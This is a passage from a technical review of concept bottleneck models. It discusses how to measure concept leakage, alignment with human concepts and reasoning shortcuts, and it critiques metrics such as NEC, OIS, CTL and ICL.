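Two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one linear step. With at least $d$ independent concepts, $W$ can be any linear classifier on the embedding, whatever the concepts are called.

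Tapli and colleagues therefore added a nonlinear step to the concept encoder. When they replaced relevant concepts with random words, accuracy on ImageNet100 fell from 85.47% to about 60%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing. The nonlinear step makes the choice of concepts matter more, but it doesn't guarantee that a concept has the meaning of its name.

### Accuracy with only a few concepts

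Srivastava and colleagues responded to the problem by limiting how many concepts each class can use. Their Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[(W_f)_{ij} \neq 0\big]$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if concept $j$ has a nonzero weight for class $i$ and 0 otherwise. If three classes use 4, 5 and 6 concepts, the NEC is 5. A penalty on the weights forces more of them to 0, and researchers can increase it until the NEC reaches a chosen value. They then compare models by their accuracy at an NEC of 5, called ANEC-5. A few well-chosen phrases may be enough to identify a class, while a model usually needs many random ones. Five concepts are also few enough for a person to read.

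Srivastava and colleagues proposed a model, VLG-CBM, along with the metric. A language model generates candidate concepts for each class, and an object detector called Grounding DINO searches the training images for them. VLG-CBM drops concepts that the detector never finds, such as "loud music". On five benchmarks, VLG-CBM exceeded earlier methods by 4.27% to 51.09% on ANEC-5.

Wang and Paschke lower the number of effective concepts (NEC) by using a decision tree with a few concepts at each branch. The tree might first separate animals from vehicles and then one animal from another. On CIFAR-10, its NEC was 6.9, compared with 57.7 for LaBo. Its accuracy was 91.59% with chosen concepts and 76.46% with random phrases, a much larger gap than LaBo's. But the tree also used "orange streaks" to identify a belted kingfisher that had none. Wang and Paschke suspect this happens because CLIP compares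 whole images with whole texts and doesn't locate the property in the image.

NEC counts concepts but does not measure the information they contain. The leaky red-wing concept has an NEC of at most 1, yet a linear label predictor can identify all four species from it by dividing its range of values into four intervals.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses a generalisation of NEC but reports that VLG-CBM still has leakage, because its concept labels depend on the class. The detector searches each training image only for the concepts suggested for that image's class. Suppose species A and B both have red wings, but the language model suggests "red wing" only for A. Every training photograph of B then gets the label "no red wing", even when the red wing is visible. The encoder therefore learns a "red wing" concept that partly represents whether the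 language model listed red wings for the species.

### Where the encoder looks

An encoder can predict a concept correctly for the wrong reason even when people supply the labels. Suppose an encoder is trained only on photographs of species A and D, in which all the red-winged birds, and no others, have pointed beaks. An encoder that uses only the beak then predicts "red wing" perfectly. Completeness is 1, and leakage is 0 because wing and beak carry the same information in these photographs. The error appears only when the encoder is tested on species B, which has a red wing but no pointed beak.

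Saliency maps are one way to look for this kind of error. They estimate how much a small change to each pixel would change a concept's value, so the map for "red wing" should highlight the wing. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) applied such methods to CBMs and concluded that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input, even though the models were trained on concept labels.

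In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Obey Locality?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the same idea by changing the input. A concept is local if its value depends only on the relevant part of the input. Repainting the beak, for example, shouldn't change the value of "red wing". They found that CBMs can fail this test even when the concepts are independent and occupy separate parts of the input. Correlated concepts can also produce accurate models that don't learn locality.

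Changing the input gives more direct evidence of what the network uses than a saliency map, which only approximates it. But using other parts of the image isn't always a mistake. A birdwatcher who recognises a species from its beak can infer the colour of a wing hidden behind a branch, and CUB's class-level labels reward this kind of inference. The user, though, can't tell whether a score of 0.9 for "red wing" reflects something visible in the photograph or a guess based on the species.

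### Alignment with a person's concepts

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso argue that a learned concept is interpretable only to a particular person, and only if it has the meaning that person attaches to its name. For example, a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which a patient wouldn't understand.

In GlanceNets, Marconato and colleagues compared learned concepts with the factors that generate an image. In the later account, learned concepts should instead match a person's concepts, which form a vocabulary separate from those factors. For instance, biological processes determine how a ripe apple looks, but most people know only the resulting redness.

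To explain alignment, they imagine a person with one knob for each of their own concepts and a display of the model's learned variables. The person turns the "red wing" knob and watches the display. If one variable moves steadily and the others stay still, the person can safely call it "red wing". Formally, each learned variable $M_j$ must have the form

$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j\big)$$

where $G_{\pi(j)}$ is a single human concept and $N_j$ is independent noise. As in GlanceNets, $M_j$ must also rise or fall steadily with that concept, on average.

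The first requirement is equivalent to disentanglement, in which each variable in a representation responds to only one factor. The second makes alignment stricter than disentanglement. Suppose a radiologist grades bone spurs from 0 to 3, and a learned concept represents these grades as 2, 0, 3 and 1. The concept contains exactly the information in the grade, so it is disentangled and has no leakage. It is also complete for any task that depends only on the grade. But when the concept's value rises, the radiologist can't tell whether the bone spur has grown or shrunk.

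Marconato, Passerini and Teso also study leakage, using a label that depends only on factors the learned concepts shouldn't contain, such as the position of a shape when the concepts are its type and size. They define leakage, $\Lambda$, as the improvement in average log-likelihood when the best predictor of that label can use the learned concepts. They prove that $\Lambda$ is 0 if the concepts are aligned and the factors can vary independently. The converse is false, because the scrambled grades don't leak but aren't aligned.

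Even $\Lambda = 0$ is weaker evidence than the paper claims. The paper uses the data-processing inequality to infer that the learned concepts then contain no information about the excluded factors $G'$. But that inequality gives $I(M;Y) \leq I(M;G')$, so $I(M;G')$ can be positive even when $I(M;Y)$ is zero. Suppose a shape concept also reveals the shape's vertical position, while the label depends only on its horizontal position. The concept can't help predict this label, so $\Lambda$ is 0, even though the concept contains information that its name doesn't cover. A test with a label that depends on vertical position would expose that information.

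Testing alignment directly is easy for computer-generated shapes, where a researcher can change one property and keep the rest fixed, but much harder for x-rays of real patients. Human concepts also influence each other. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so changing the "temperature" concept should also change the "colour" concept. The paper extends its definition to such cases, but Marconato, Passerini and Teso acknowledge that no existing metric can measure alignment in these cases.

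They also don't require perfect alignment. People communicate successfully despite small differences in what they mean by a word, and a model that judges whether apples are ripe needs alignment only for the concepts that appear in its explanations. Alignment is also not enough by itself, since a tired or overloaded user may still misread a clear explanation.

### Right labels from the wrong concepts

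A reasoning shortcut is a way of predicting the right labels from wrongly assigned concepts. Suppose a park warden needs to know only whether a bird's wing and beak agree, so the label is 1 for species A and D and 0 for B and C. The label predictor is a fixed rule that returns 1 if the two concept values are equal. The encoder trains on these labels alone, without concept labels. All three of the following encoders then predict every label correctly:

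| Species | Label | Intended concepts | Both reversed | Wing always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| C | 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| D | 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

For each species, two of the four possible pairs of values give the right label. So $2^4 = 16$ encoders make no mistakes on the task, and only one uses the concepts as intended.

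Measures of information don't detect the problem with the encoder that reverses both concepts. Each concept is always wrong, but a reversed answer carries exactly as much information as the right one, so the concepts are complete and have no leakage. A birdwatcher would notice the problem as soon as she corrected a concept. For species A, correcting the wing from 0 to 1 changes the concepts from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the model then predicts the wrong species where it had been right before.

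Leakage measures do detect the third encoder. Its "beak" concept contains the full 1-bit label, while the true beak shape alone gives no information about the label. Alignment also excludes this encoder, because changing the wing changes the "beak" variable. But alignment accepts the reversed encoder, because each variable falls steadily as its property appears. Someone would still have to notice the reversal and rename the concepts.

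Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* that researchers first found such shortcuts in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logical rules, and later extended the findings to CBMs. Concept labels work well against shortcuts in the warden's case. Labelling only the wing for all four species leaves one of the 16 encoders, because the wing and the agreement label together determine the beak.

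### Concepts labelled by foundation models

If labels give concepts their meaning, the quality of the labels becomes important. Debole and colleagues tested what happens when foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, supply them instead of people. They gave every CBM the same list of concepts and compared the automatic labels with the human ones. Precision is the share of "yes" labels that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that get a "yes". Both are averages over the concepts:

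| Precision / recall | 3dshapes | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labels were worst for simple coloured solids. Debole and colleagues suspect that these computer-generated images are too unlike the photographs the models were trained on, since the models can surely recognise a colour such as red.

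They then trained CBMs with these labels. The next table compares a standard CBM, trained on human labels, with VLG-CBM and with Label-free CBM, which learns to reproduce CLIP's similarity scores. Label F1 combines precision and recall on the task. Disentanglement measures how close each learned concept comes to predicting only one true concept. With two true concepts, it is 0 if a learned concept is equally important for predicting both, and about 0.53 if the importance is split 90 to 10.

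| Dataset | Model | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes | Standard CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Standard CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| CUB | Standard CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
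| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Label-free CBM nearly matched or exceeded the standard CBM on every task, but its concepts were much worse. On CUB, it scored only 0.01 on the leakage measure that Debole and colleagues used, compared with 0.10 for the standard CBM. A researcher who checked only accuracy and leakage might have preferred the model with the poorer concepts.

The AUC values need some caution, because a value of 0.25 would mean that the model tends to rank images without a property above those with it. Debole and colleagues attribute the low values to poor labels, but poor labels don't explain why the values would fall so far below chance. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute values, and the disentanglement scores show the same pattern.

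Debole and colleagues also found lower label accuracy on CUB than was reported in the original papers on these methods, which used much longer concept lists, with up to ten thousand entries. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list lets the bottleneck retain more information about the label even if the concepts are meaningless, as one would expect from the tests with random words.

### What labels and corrections can fix

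People label an ordinary CBM's concepts and can correct them, which protects it from the most extreme of these failures. A scrambled, random or reversed concept would fail a simple check against the human labels, however complete the set was. Good labels also improved the automatically labelled models. VLG-CBM had its best concepts on CUB, where Grounding DINO's labels were most accurate.

Labels constrain the encoder less when concepts always occur together. If every red-winged bird in the training data has a pointed beak, an encoder that uses the wing and one that uses the beak can fit the labels equally well. More photographs of the same two species wouldn't distinguish these encoders, but a few of species B would. The standard CBM reached a disentanglement of 0.99 on 3dshapes, whose generator can combine the properties freely, but 0.74 on CelebA, which has real faces with correlated features.

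Labels also express the meaning intended by whoever supplied them. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* notes that annotations usually come from general sources, not from the person who will use the model. Crowdworkers could label birds, but not concepts for a medical specialist. The paper suggests training on general labels, then adjusting the model with a small number from the user, which could work well if the general labels already contain most of what the user needs. According to the paper, matching an unaligned representation to $\ell$ yes-or-no concepts might take up to $2^\ell$ examples, while an aligned one needs a number proportional to $\ell$. For ten concepts, that could mean 1,024 examples instead of about ten.

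Corrections mainly test the label predictor. In an independently trained CBM, the label predictor has learned from true concept values, so entering 1 for "red wing" means what the annotators meant by it. But the correction replaces the encoder's output, so it can't show which part of the image the encoder used. A model whose "red wing" concept depends on the beak could respond perfectly to every correction and still give the wrong "red wing" value for the next bird of species B.

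## Measuring leakage in single concepts and pairs of concepts

Two models can be equally accurate on every concept and still leak very different amounts of information. Parisini and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a hard CBM with two soft ones on a small version of TabularToy, which has two concepts and a label that is 1 if at least one of them holds. At a threshold of 0.5, the hard model and the soft model with a concept weight of $\lambda = 1$ were almost equally accurate on the first concept. But the soft model's probabilities for that concept also varied with the second concept and with the label. In the soft model with $\lambda = 0.01$, the distribution of these probabilities looked more like the label's distribution than the concept's.

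Measuring leakage requires a baseline, because the true concepts also carry information about the label and about each other. The simplest scores are calculated by comparing the learned values with the true ones, one concept or one pair at a time.

### The impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two scores in the same 2023 paper that introduced the synthetic datasets. Both measure how well a separate network can predict a true concept from learned concepts meant to describe other concepts.

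The oracle impurity score (OIS) works on pairs. Computing it takes four steps.

1. For each pair of concepts $i$ and $j$, train a small network to predict the true value of concept $j$ from the learned representation of concept $i$.
2. Enter the network's AUC in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix, $\pi(\hat{c}, c)$.
3. Fill a second matrix, $\pi(c, c)$, in the same way, but predict from the true value of concept $i$.
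4. Subtract the second matrix from the first and combine the differences into one number:

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat{c},c) - \pi(c,c) \big\rVert_F$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A useful predictor has an AUC between 0.5 and 1, so two entries differ by at most 0.5, and the factor $2/k$ keeps the score between 0 and 1.

In the park with four species, suppose the beak concept is perfect and the red-wing concept has the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for species A to D. A network can predict the beak from these values with an AUC of 1, compared with 0.5 from the true wing colour. The other three entries are the same in both matrices, so the OIS is $\frac{2}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

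If nobody had labelled the beak, the model would have only one concept, and there would be no other concept for the OIS to test whether the red-wing values predict. Those values would still identify all four species. Parisini and colleagues point out that the OIS covers interconcept leakage but not concept-task leakage.

The niche impurity score (NIS) extends the idea to groups by measuring how well several learned concepts together predict a true concept outside the group. This matters because two learned concepts may each be useless for predicting the beak but predict it together, like the tosses in XOR. The score is an AUC, so 0.5 means that the groups contain no information about the concepts outside them, and 1 means that they predict those concepts perfectly.

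Parisini and colleagues found problems with both scores. Hard CBMs, which they treat as free of leakage by construction, had a clearly positive OIS on every dataset they tried, about as high as that of models that leaked heavily. The OIS also varied between evaluations of the same model, because each evaluation trains new networks from random starting points. The NIS was high for every hard CBM and tended to be lower for models that leaked more.

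The formula for the OIS may explain part of its bias. Squaring removes the sign of each difference, so random errors add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose there is no leakage in TabularToy, which has three concepts, but each of the six AUCs between different concepts is off by 0.05. The OIS is then $\frac{2}{3}\sqrt{6 \times 0.05^2} = 0.08$. If the diagonal entries count too, the score also rises when the encoder predicts its own concepts badly, even without leakage.

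The NIS has a different weakness. Its reference point of 0.5 doesn't account for real dependencies between concepts, so accurate concepts that depend on each other would raise the score even without leakage. This can't fully explain the high values, because they also occurred on datasets with independent concepts.

Cost is a further obstacle. The OIS needs $k(k-1)$ networks, which is 6 for TabularToy but 12,432 for the 112 concepts of CUB.

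### Leakage scores in bits

Parisini and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, replaced the extra networks with mutual information. Their concept-task leakage score (CTL) for concept $i$ is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\big(0,\; I(\hat{c}_i;y) - I(c_i;y)\big)}{H(y)}$$

The score is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the learned concept removes, minus the share that the true concept removes. Dividing by $H(y)$ keeps the score between 0 and 1 and makes tasks with different numbers of classes comparable. If the learned concept is less informative than the true one, the score is 0, because Parisini and colleagues consider this poor concept learning rather than leakage. The CTL of a model is the average over its concepts. Parisini and colleagues also allow a weighted average when some concepts matter more than others.

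The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison for two concepts:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; r(\hat{c}_i,\hat{c}_j) - r(c_i,c_j)\big), \qquad r(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

Here $r$ is the information that two concepts share, divided by the geometric mean of their entropies. The model's ICL is the average score over all pairs of different concepts. Unlike the OIS, which compares a learned concept with a true one, the ICL compares two learned concepts.

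For the leaky model in the park, both scores are easy to compute by hand. The label has an entropy of 2 bits. The learned red-wing concept removes all of it and the true wing colour removes 1 bit, so

$$\text{CTL}_{\text{wing}} = \frac{2}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = 0.5$$

The beak concept is perfect, so its CTL is 0, and the model's CTL is 0.25. For the ICL, the learned red-wing concept has four equally common values and an entropy of 2 bits, the beak concept has an entropy of 1 bit, and the two share 1 bit. The true concepts share nothing, which gives

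$$\text{ICL}_{\text{wing, beak}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2 \times 1}} - 0 = 0.71$$

If only species A and D lived in the park, the true wing colour would already reveal the beak and the species. The subtracted terms would both be 1, and both scores would be 0 whatever the encoder did. So the baseline prevents the scores from counting a real connection between wing and beak as leakage.

The upper limit of 1 on the ICL assumes that the concepts take discrete values, as in the park example. The entropy of a continuous variable depends on its scale and can be negative. For example, values spread evenly over an interval of width 0.1 have an entropy of $\log_2 0.1 \approx -3.3$ bits. Turning probabilities into logits changes this entropy but not the mutual information, so the ICLs of soft and logit models may differ partly because of the scale. The CTL avoids this problem because it divides only by the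 entropy of the label.

### Estimating bits from neighbours

A soft concept rarely takes exactly the same value twice, so researchers can't rely on counting how often each combination of values occurs. Parisini and colleagues instead use the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, which is based on distances between examples, with three nearest neighbours.

Take 1,000 photographs and plot each as a point, with one learned concept on each axis. For every point, the method draws the smallest square around it that reaches its third-nearest neighbour. It then counts how many points lie within the square's width along the first axis, $n_1$, and how many lie within its height along the second, $n_2$. The estimate is roughly the average of

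$$\log_2 \frac{3 \times 1000}{n_1 \times n_2}$$

If the concepts are unrelated and their values evenly spread, a square that holds 3 of 1,000 points covers about 5.5% of the range on each axis. About 55 points fall within its width and about 55 within its height, so the fraction is close to 1 and the estimate is close to 0 bits. If one concept is a copy of the other, only those 3 points fall within the square's width or height, and the estimate is $\log_2(3000/9) = 8.4$ bits. The exact formula replaces the logarithm with a related function that corrects for small counts.

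The estimator doesn't require training, so repeated measurements vary less than those of the OIS. Because they still vary, Parisini and colleagues compare models with a rule that accounts for uncertainty. Under this rule, model A leaks more than model B if its CTL and ICL are both higher with high statistical confidence, or if one is higher and the other doesn't clearly differ. If the CTL is higher for A and the ICL is higher for B, the rule doesn't rank the models.

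### Checking the scores against corrections

A leakage score should be near 0 when there is no leakage. On hard CBMs, neither the CTL nor the ICL differed significantly from 0, whether the true concepts were strongly or weakly connected. This test relies on the premise that hard concepts can't leak, which is disputed.

For models that do leak, Parisini and colleagues needed an outside measure to compare with their scores. They used the accuracy that remains after a program has replaced every predicted concept with its true value:

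$$S_{\text{int}} = a_{\text{true}} - a_{\text{corrected}}$$

Here $a_{\text{true}}$ is the accuracy of a label predictor of the same kind trained separately on true concepts, and $a_{\text{corrected}}$ is the accuracy of the model when all its concepts are corrected. Subtracting from $a_{\text{true}}$ instead of from 1 avoids counting as leakage any errors that a label predictor trained on true concepts would also make. A successfully trained hard CBM has an $S_{\text{int}}$ of 0 because its label predictor learned from true concepts.

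They then looked for pairs of models with almost the same accuracy but different values of $S_{\text{int}}$:

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | $S_{\text{int}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy(0.25) | Soft, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| | Logit, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites(0) | Logit, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| | Logit, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
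| 3dshapes(0) | Soft, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| | Soft, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

The two 3dshapes models show that high accuracy can hide leakage. Both predict every concept and label correctly, but replacing the second model's predicted concepts with their true values lowers its label accuracy from 100% to about 33%. Every predicted probability was already on the correct side of 0.5, so the replacement only rounded it to 0 or 1. The label predictor must therefore have relied on the exact probabilities. In all three pairs of models, the CTL and ICL correctly identified the model with more leakage, while the confidence intervals of the OIS were too wide to tell which model leaked more.

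A broader test covered eight settings with at least 60 trained models each. One of them was HAM10K, a set of magnified photographs of skin lesions with 18 visual concepts, where the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. The models were soft and logit CBMs with different concept weights. The table gives the correlation of each score with $S_{\text{int}}$:

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
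|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy(0.25) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy(0.75) | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites(0) | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites(4) | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes(0) | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes(5) | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The CTL had a higher correlation than the OIS in all eight settings, and its correlations were all significant at the 5% level. The OIS had a slightly higher correlation than the ICL in three settings: 3dshapes(5) and both versions of dSprites. Parisini and colleagues write that both of their scores systematically outperform the OIS across all datasets, but their figures support this only for the CTL.

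A correlation of 0.84 means the score accounts for about 71% of the variation in $S_{\text{int}}$, and one of 0.49 means about 24%. The lowest correlation is for HAM10K, the only medical dataset in the test and the closest to the uses people want interpretable models for. A hospital that measured the CTL of a skin-lesion model could therefore predict only roughly how badly corrections would go.

The correlations may also make the scores look better than they are. The concept weight $\lambda$ ranged from 0.01 to 10 for most of the synthetic datasets, and a low weight both raises leakage and makes corrections less effective. Any quantity that falls as $\lambda$ rises would therefore correlate with $S_{\text{int}}$ to some extent. A stricter test would compare many models with the same concept weight and encoding. The pairs in the first table are closer to such a test, but there are only three,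 and the models in each pair still differ in one of these settings.

$S_{\text{int}}$ is also an imperfect standard. Parisini and colleagues regard poor results after corrections as reliable evidence of leakage, but they don't regard good results as evidence of no leakage. Even a perfect measure of leakage would correlate less with $S_{\text{int}}$ if it picked up harmless traces. For logit models, the result may also depend on which number stands for "yes", as it did under the percentile rule of Koh and colleagues.

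### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues used the two scores to identify which design choices cause leakage. The most familiar cause is weak concept supervision. Raising the concept supervision weight $\lambda$ reduced leakage in soft and logit models, but only down to a minimum above zero that depended on the type of model. Raising it further could lower task accuracy or increase leakage. On TabularToy(0.25), only three of five training runs exceeded 90% task accuracy at each of the weights 10, 20 and 50, and in soft models on 3dshapes(0), leakage rose again to well above its minimum. Parisini and colleagues recommend using the scores to find the range of weights in which leakage is lowest.

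Leakage also depends on the encoding. The minimum was higher for logit models than for soft ones on every dataset, and raising $\lambda$ reduced their leakage less. At low $\lambda$, both types leaked about equally. Since a sigmoid preserves information, the difference must come from what the models learn. One likely reason is that strong supervision pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, where small differences hardly affect the concept loss. A concept with a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.010, and one with 0.999 has a loss of 0.001. Their probabilities differ by only 0.009, but their logits are 4.6 and 6.9, a gap that a label predictor can easily use.

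To study missing concepts, Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts from each of five datasets, then trained soft CBMs on each dataset at three concept weights. The table shows the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true values of the remaining concepts. With the full concept sets, this accuracy was 99.9% or higher on every dataset.

| Dataset | Concepts removed | Accuracy from the remaining true concepts |
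|---|---|---|
| TabularToy(0.25) | 1 of 3 | 78.6% |
| dSprites(0) | 2 of 5 | 74.9% |
| 3dshapes(0) | 2 of 6 | 65.5% |
| CUB | 90 of 112 | 83.6% |
| HAM10K | 8 of 18 | 84.0% |

Leakage was higher with the incomplete set in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and weight. At low weights, task accuracy stayed about as high as with the full set, so the models had replaced the missing concepts with leaked information. At high weights, accuracy fell. These results agree with the argument that a bottleneck needs either the missing concepts or leakage to keep its accuracy. A designer who raises $\lambda$ on an incomplete set therefore gets a lower leakage score but loses accuracy.

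A label predictor that is too simple has a similar effect. Designers often choose a linear one because a person can read its weights. The encoder can then compute combinations that a weighted sum can't express, such as XOR, and store them in the concepts. Parisini and colleagues changed the labels of three synthetic datasets so that a linear label predictor trained on true concepts reached only 68.7%, 80.7% and 85.9% accuracy. Leakage was higher than with the original labels in 7 of 9 combinations of dataset and concept supervision weight, and strong concept supervision generally didn't offset this.

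The first of those percentages, for TabularToy(0.25), is puzzling because a linear label predictor could have reached 100%. According to the published formula, the new label is 1 if $c_1 + c_2 + c_3 - c_1c_2 \geq 2$, which holds when the third concept is present together with at least one of the others. The linear rule $2c_3 + c_1 + c_2 \geq 3$ gives the same answer for all eight combinations of concept values. Either the experiment used a different formula, or training did not find the best rule. The evidence that simple label predictors cause leakage is stronger for the two image datasets.

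Missing concepts and a simple label predictor both lower accuracy and raise both scores, so a designer can't tell from the scores alone which problem a model has. But the remedies differ, since labelling more concepts won't help a label predictor that can't combine the ones it already has. Parisini and colleagues suggest training several label predictors on the true concepts before building the model, from linear to more flexible, which is in effect a completeness test. If only the linear predictor fails, the concepts are sufficient and the label predictor is too simple. If even the most flexible one fails, concepts are missing.

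If the test fails and nobody can supply more concepts, they conclude that the task isn't suited to a concept-based approach with the available data. This position is much stricter than that of Espinosa Zarlenga, who treats incomplete concept sets as normal and leakage as the way to handle them.

### Embedding models and the problem of dimensions

Leakage is harder to measure in a concept embedding model (CEM) because its label predictor receives a vector for each concept instead of a single number. In the tests by Parisini and colleagues, each vector had 16 entries. Computing the CTL would mean subtracting the information in a true concept, which is a single yes or no, from the information in 16 numbers. The result would be unreliable because the estimator's error depends on the number of dimensions.

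The estimator can't detect fine structure in 16 dimensions because even a point's nearest neighbours are far away. Suppose 1,000 points are evenly spread, so that the three nearest neighbours of a point occupy about 0.3% of the space. On a line, that is 0.3% of the range. In 16 dimensions, a cube with 0.3% of the volume has sides that cover $0.003^{1/16} \approx 70\%$ of the range on every axis. The estimator can detect fine structure in a single number, so the difference between the two estimates might reflect the estimator more than the model.

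Parisini and colleagues therefore dropped the subtraction and compared CEMs only with each other. They measured the average share of the uncertainty about the label that each mixed vector $\hat{c}_i^w$ removes:

$$\tilde{I}^{(CT)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{I(\hat{c}_i^w;y)}{H(y)}$$

They defined a similar quantity for how much information each vector contains about the other true concepts, and another for how much it contains about its own. CEMs whose vectors contained more information about the label were more accurate on the task, while concept accuracy didn't track task accuracy. Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEMs depend heavily on leakage. They add that, in the original CEM tests on CUB, removing up to 90% of the concepts barely changed task accuracy.

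Accuracy rose without a matching improvement in the concepts, which is stronger evidence of leakage than the link between label information and accuracy. That link isn't strong evidence on its own because any model that predicts the label from its bottleneck must have label information there. Without a baseline, the measure also counts the information that the true concepts would contribute.

A higher concept weight reduces interconcept leakage in ordinary CBMs, but in CEMs it made each vector more informative about the other concepts as well as its own, which was the intended effect. The CTL and ICL of the CEMs' concept probabilities still fell, much as they do in CBMs, so the leaked information had apparently moved from the probabilities into the vectors. If the true concepts are correlated, some of the vectors' added information about other concepts is legitimate, because a vector that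 represents the wing better will also predict the beak better. That doesn't explain the increase in datasets with independent concepts.

They also describe leakage that comes from training with interventions, which correct the model's concepts. A correct intervention selects whichever of a concept's two vectors, "present" or "absent", matches the truth, so this training encourages the model to make that vector especially informative about the label. Suppose that, for a bird with a red wing, the "present" vector contains the species and the "absent" vector contains noise. Confirming the red wing then improves the prediction because it selects the vector that contains the species, though the wing colour itself may contribute little.

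Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. To measure it, they take the label information in the vectors that match the truth and subtract the label information in the vectors that don't. They do this separately for "present" and "absent", then add the two differences. For example, matching vectors might remove 90% of the uncertainty about the label in the "present" case and 80% in the "absent" case, while non-matching vectors remove 50% in both. The score would be $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$, on a scale from −2 to 2. They found clearly non-zero scores on TabularToy(0.25) and CUB, and the scores were higher with stronger concept supervision and more frequent interventions during training. They found no such effect on dSprites(0), 3dshapes(0) or HAM10K.

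This casts doubt on $S_{\text{int}}$ as a test for CEMs. A CEM can have an $S_{\text{int}}$ of 0 because its vectors still contain the label after every concept has been corrected. Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEMs favour accuracy over interpretability and may be unsuitable for high-risk uses. The measurements support the first claim well, but the second depends on whether one counts the extra information as a fault, and none of these scores can separate benign leakage from harmful leakage. A vector that supplies the missing beak and one that contains the species can both raise $\tilde{I}^{(CT)}$.

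### Leaked information minus lost information

The CTL is a net figure. By the chain rule for mutual information, the difference inside it (before the division by $H(y)$) equals

$$I(\hat{c}_i;y) - I(c_i;y) = I(\hat{c}_i;y \mid c_i) - I(c_i;y \mid \hat{c}_i)$$

The first term on the right is the leakage, which is the information about the label that the learned concept adds once the true concept is known. The second term is the information about the label that the encoder has lost, which is what the true concept adds once the learned concept is known, so a poor encoder can hide leakage.

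Suppose the encoder misreads the wing in one photograph out of ten, regardless of species. The concept then carries 0.53 bits about the wing instead of 1. Suppose its decimals also reveal the shape of the beak with 85% accuracy, which adds 0.39 bits. The learned concept now contains 0.92 bits about the species and the true one contains 1 bit, so the CTL is 0 even though 0.39 bits have leaked. If a better camera removed the wing errors, the CTL would rise to 0.2, although the model leaked no more than before.

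In an extreme case, the learned "red wing" concept could encode the beak instead of the wing. Its CTL would be 0 even though it contains only leaked information, because each property supplies 1 bit about the species. The ICL would detect this if the model also had a proper beak concept, since the two learned concepts would be identical. If the encoder swapped the two concepts, both scores would be 0. A low CTL is therefore weak evidence that a concept is free of leakage unless concept accuracy is high, so researchers should report CTL and concept accuracy together.

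The cut-off at 0 is also useful, because without it a badly learned concept's negative score could cancel out another concept's leakage in the average. But the average can still hide a single leaky concept. If one of CUB's 112 concepts had a CTL of 0.5 and the rest had 0, the model's CTL would be 0.004. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage was spread unevenly and recommend checking each concept's score, which also indicates how risky it is to correct that concept.

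### A benchmark with fictional robots

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, applied both scores to four models that sort drawings of fictional robots into two types. The researchers knew the rule behind the labels, which is that a robot's type depends on a weighted sum of its physical features, such as its head shape or whether it has antennae, plus a little randomness.

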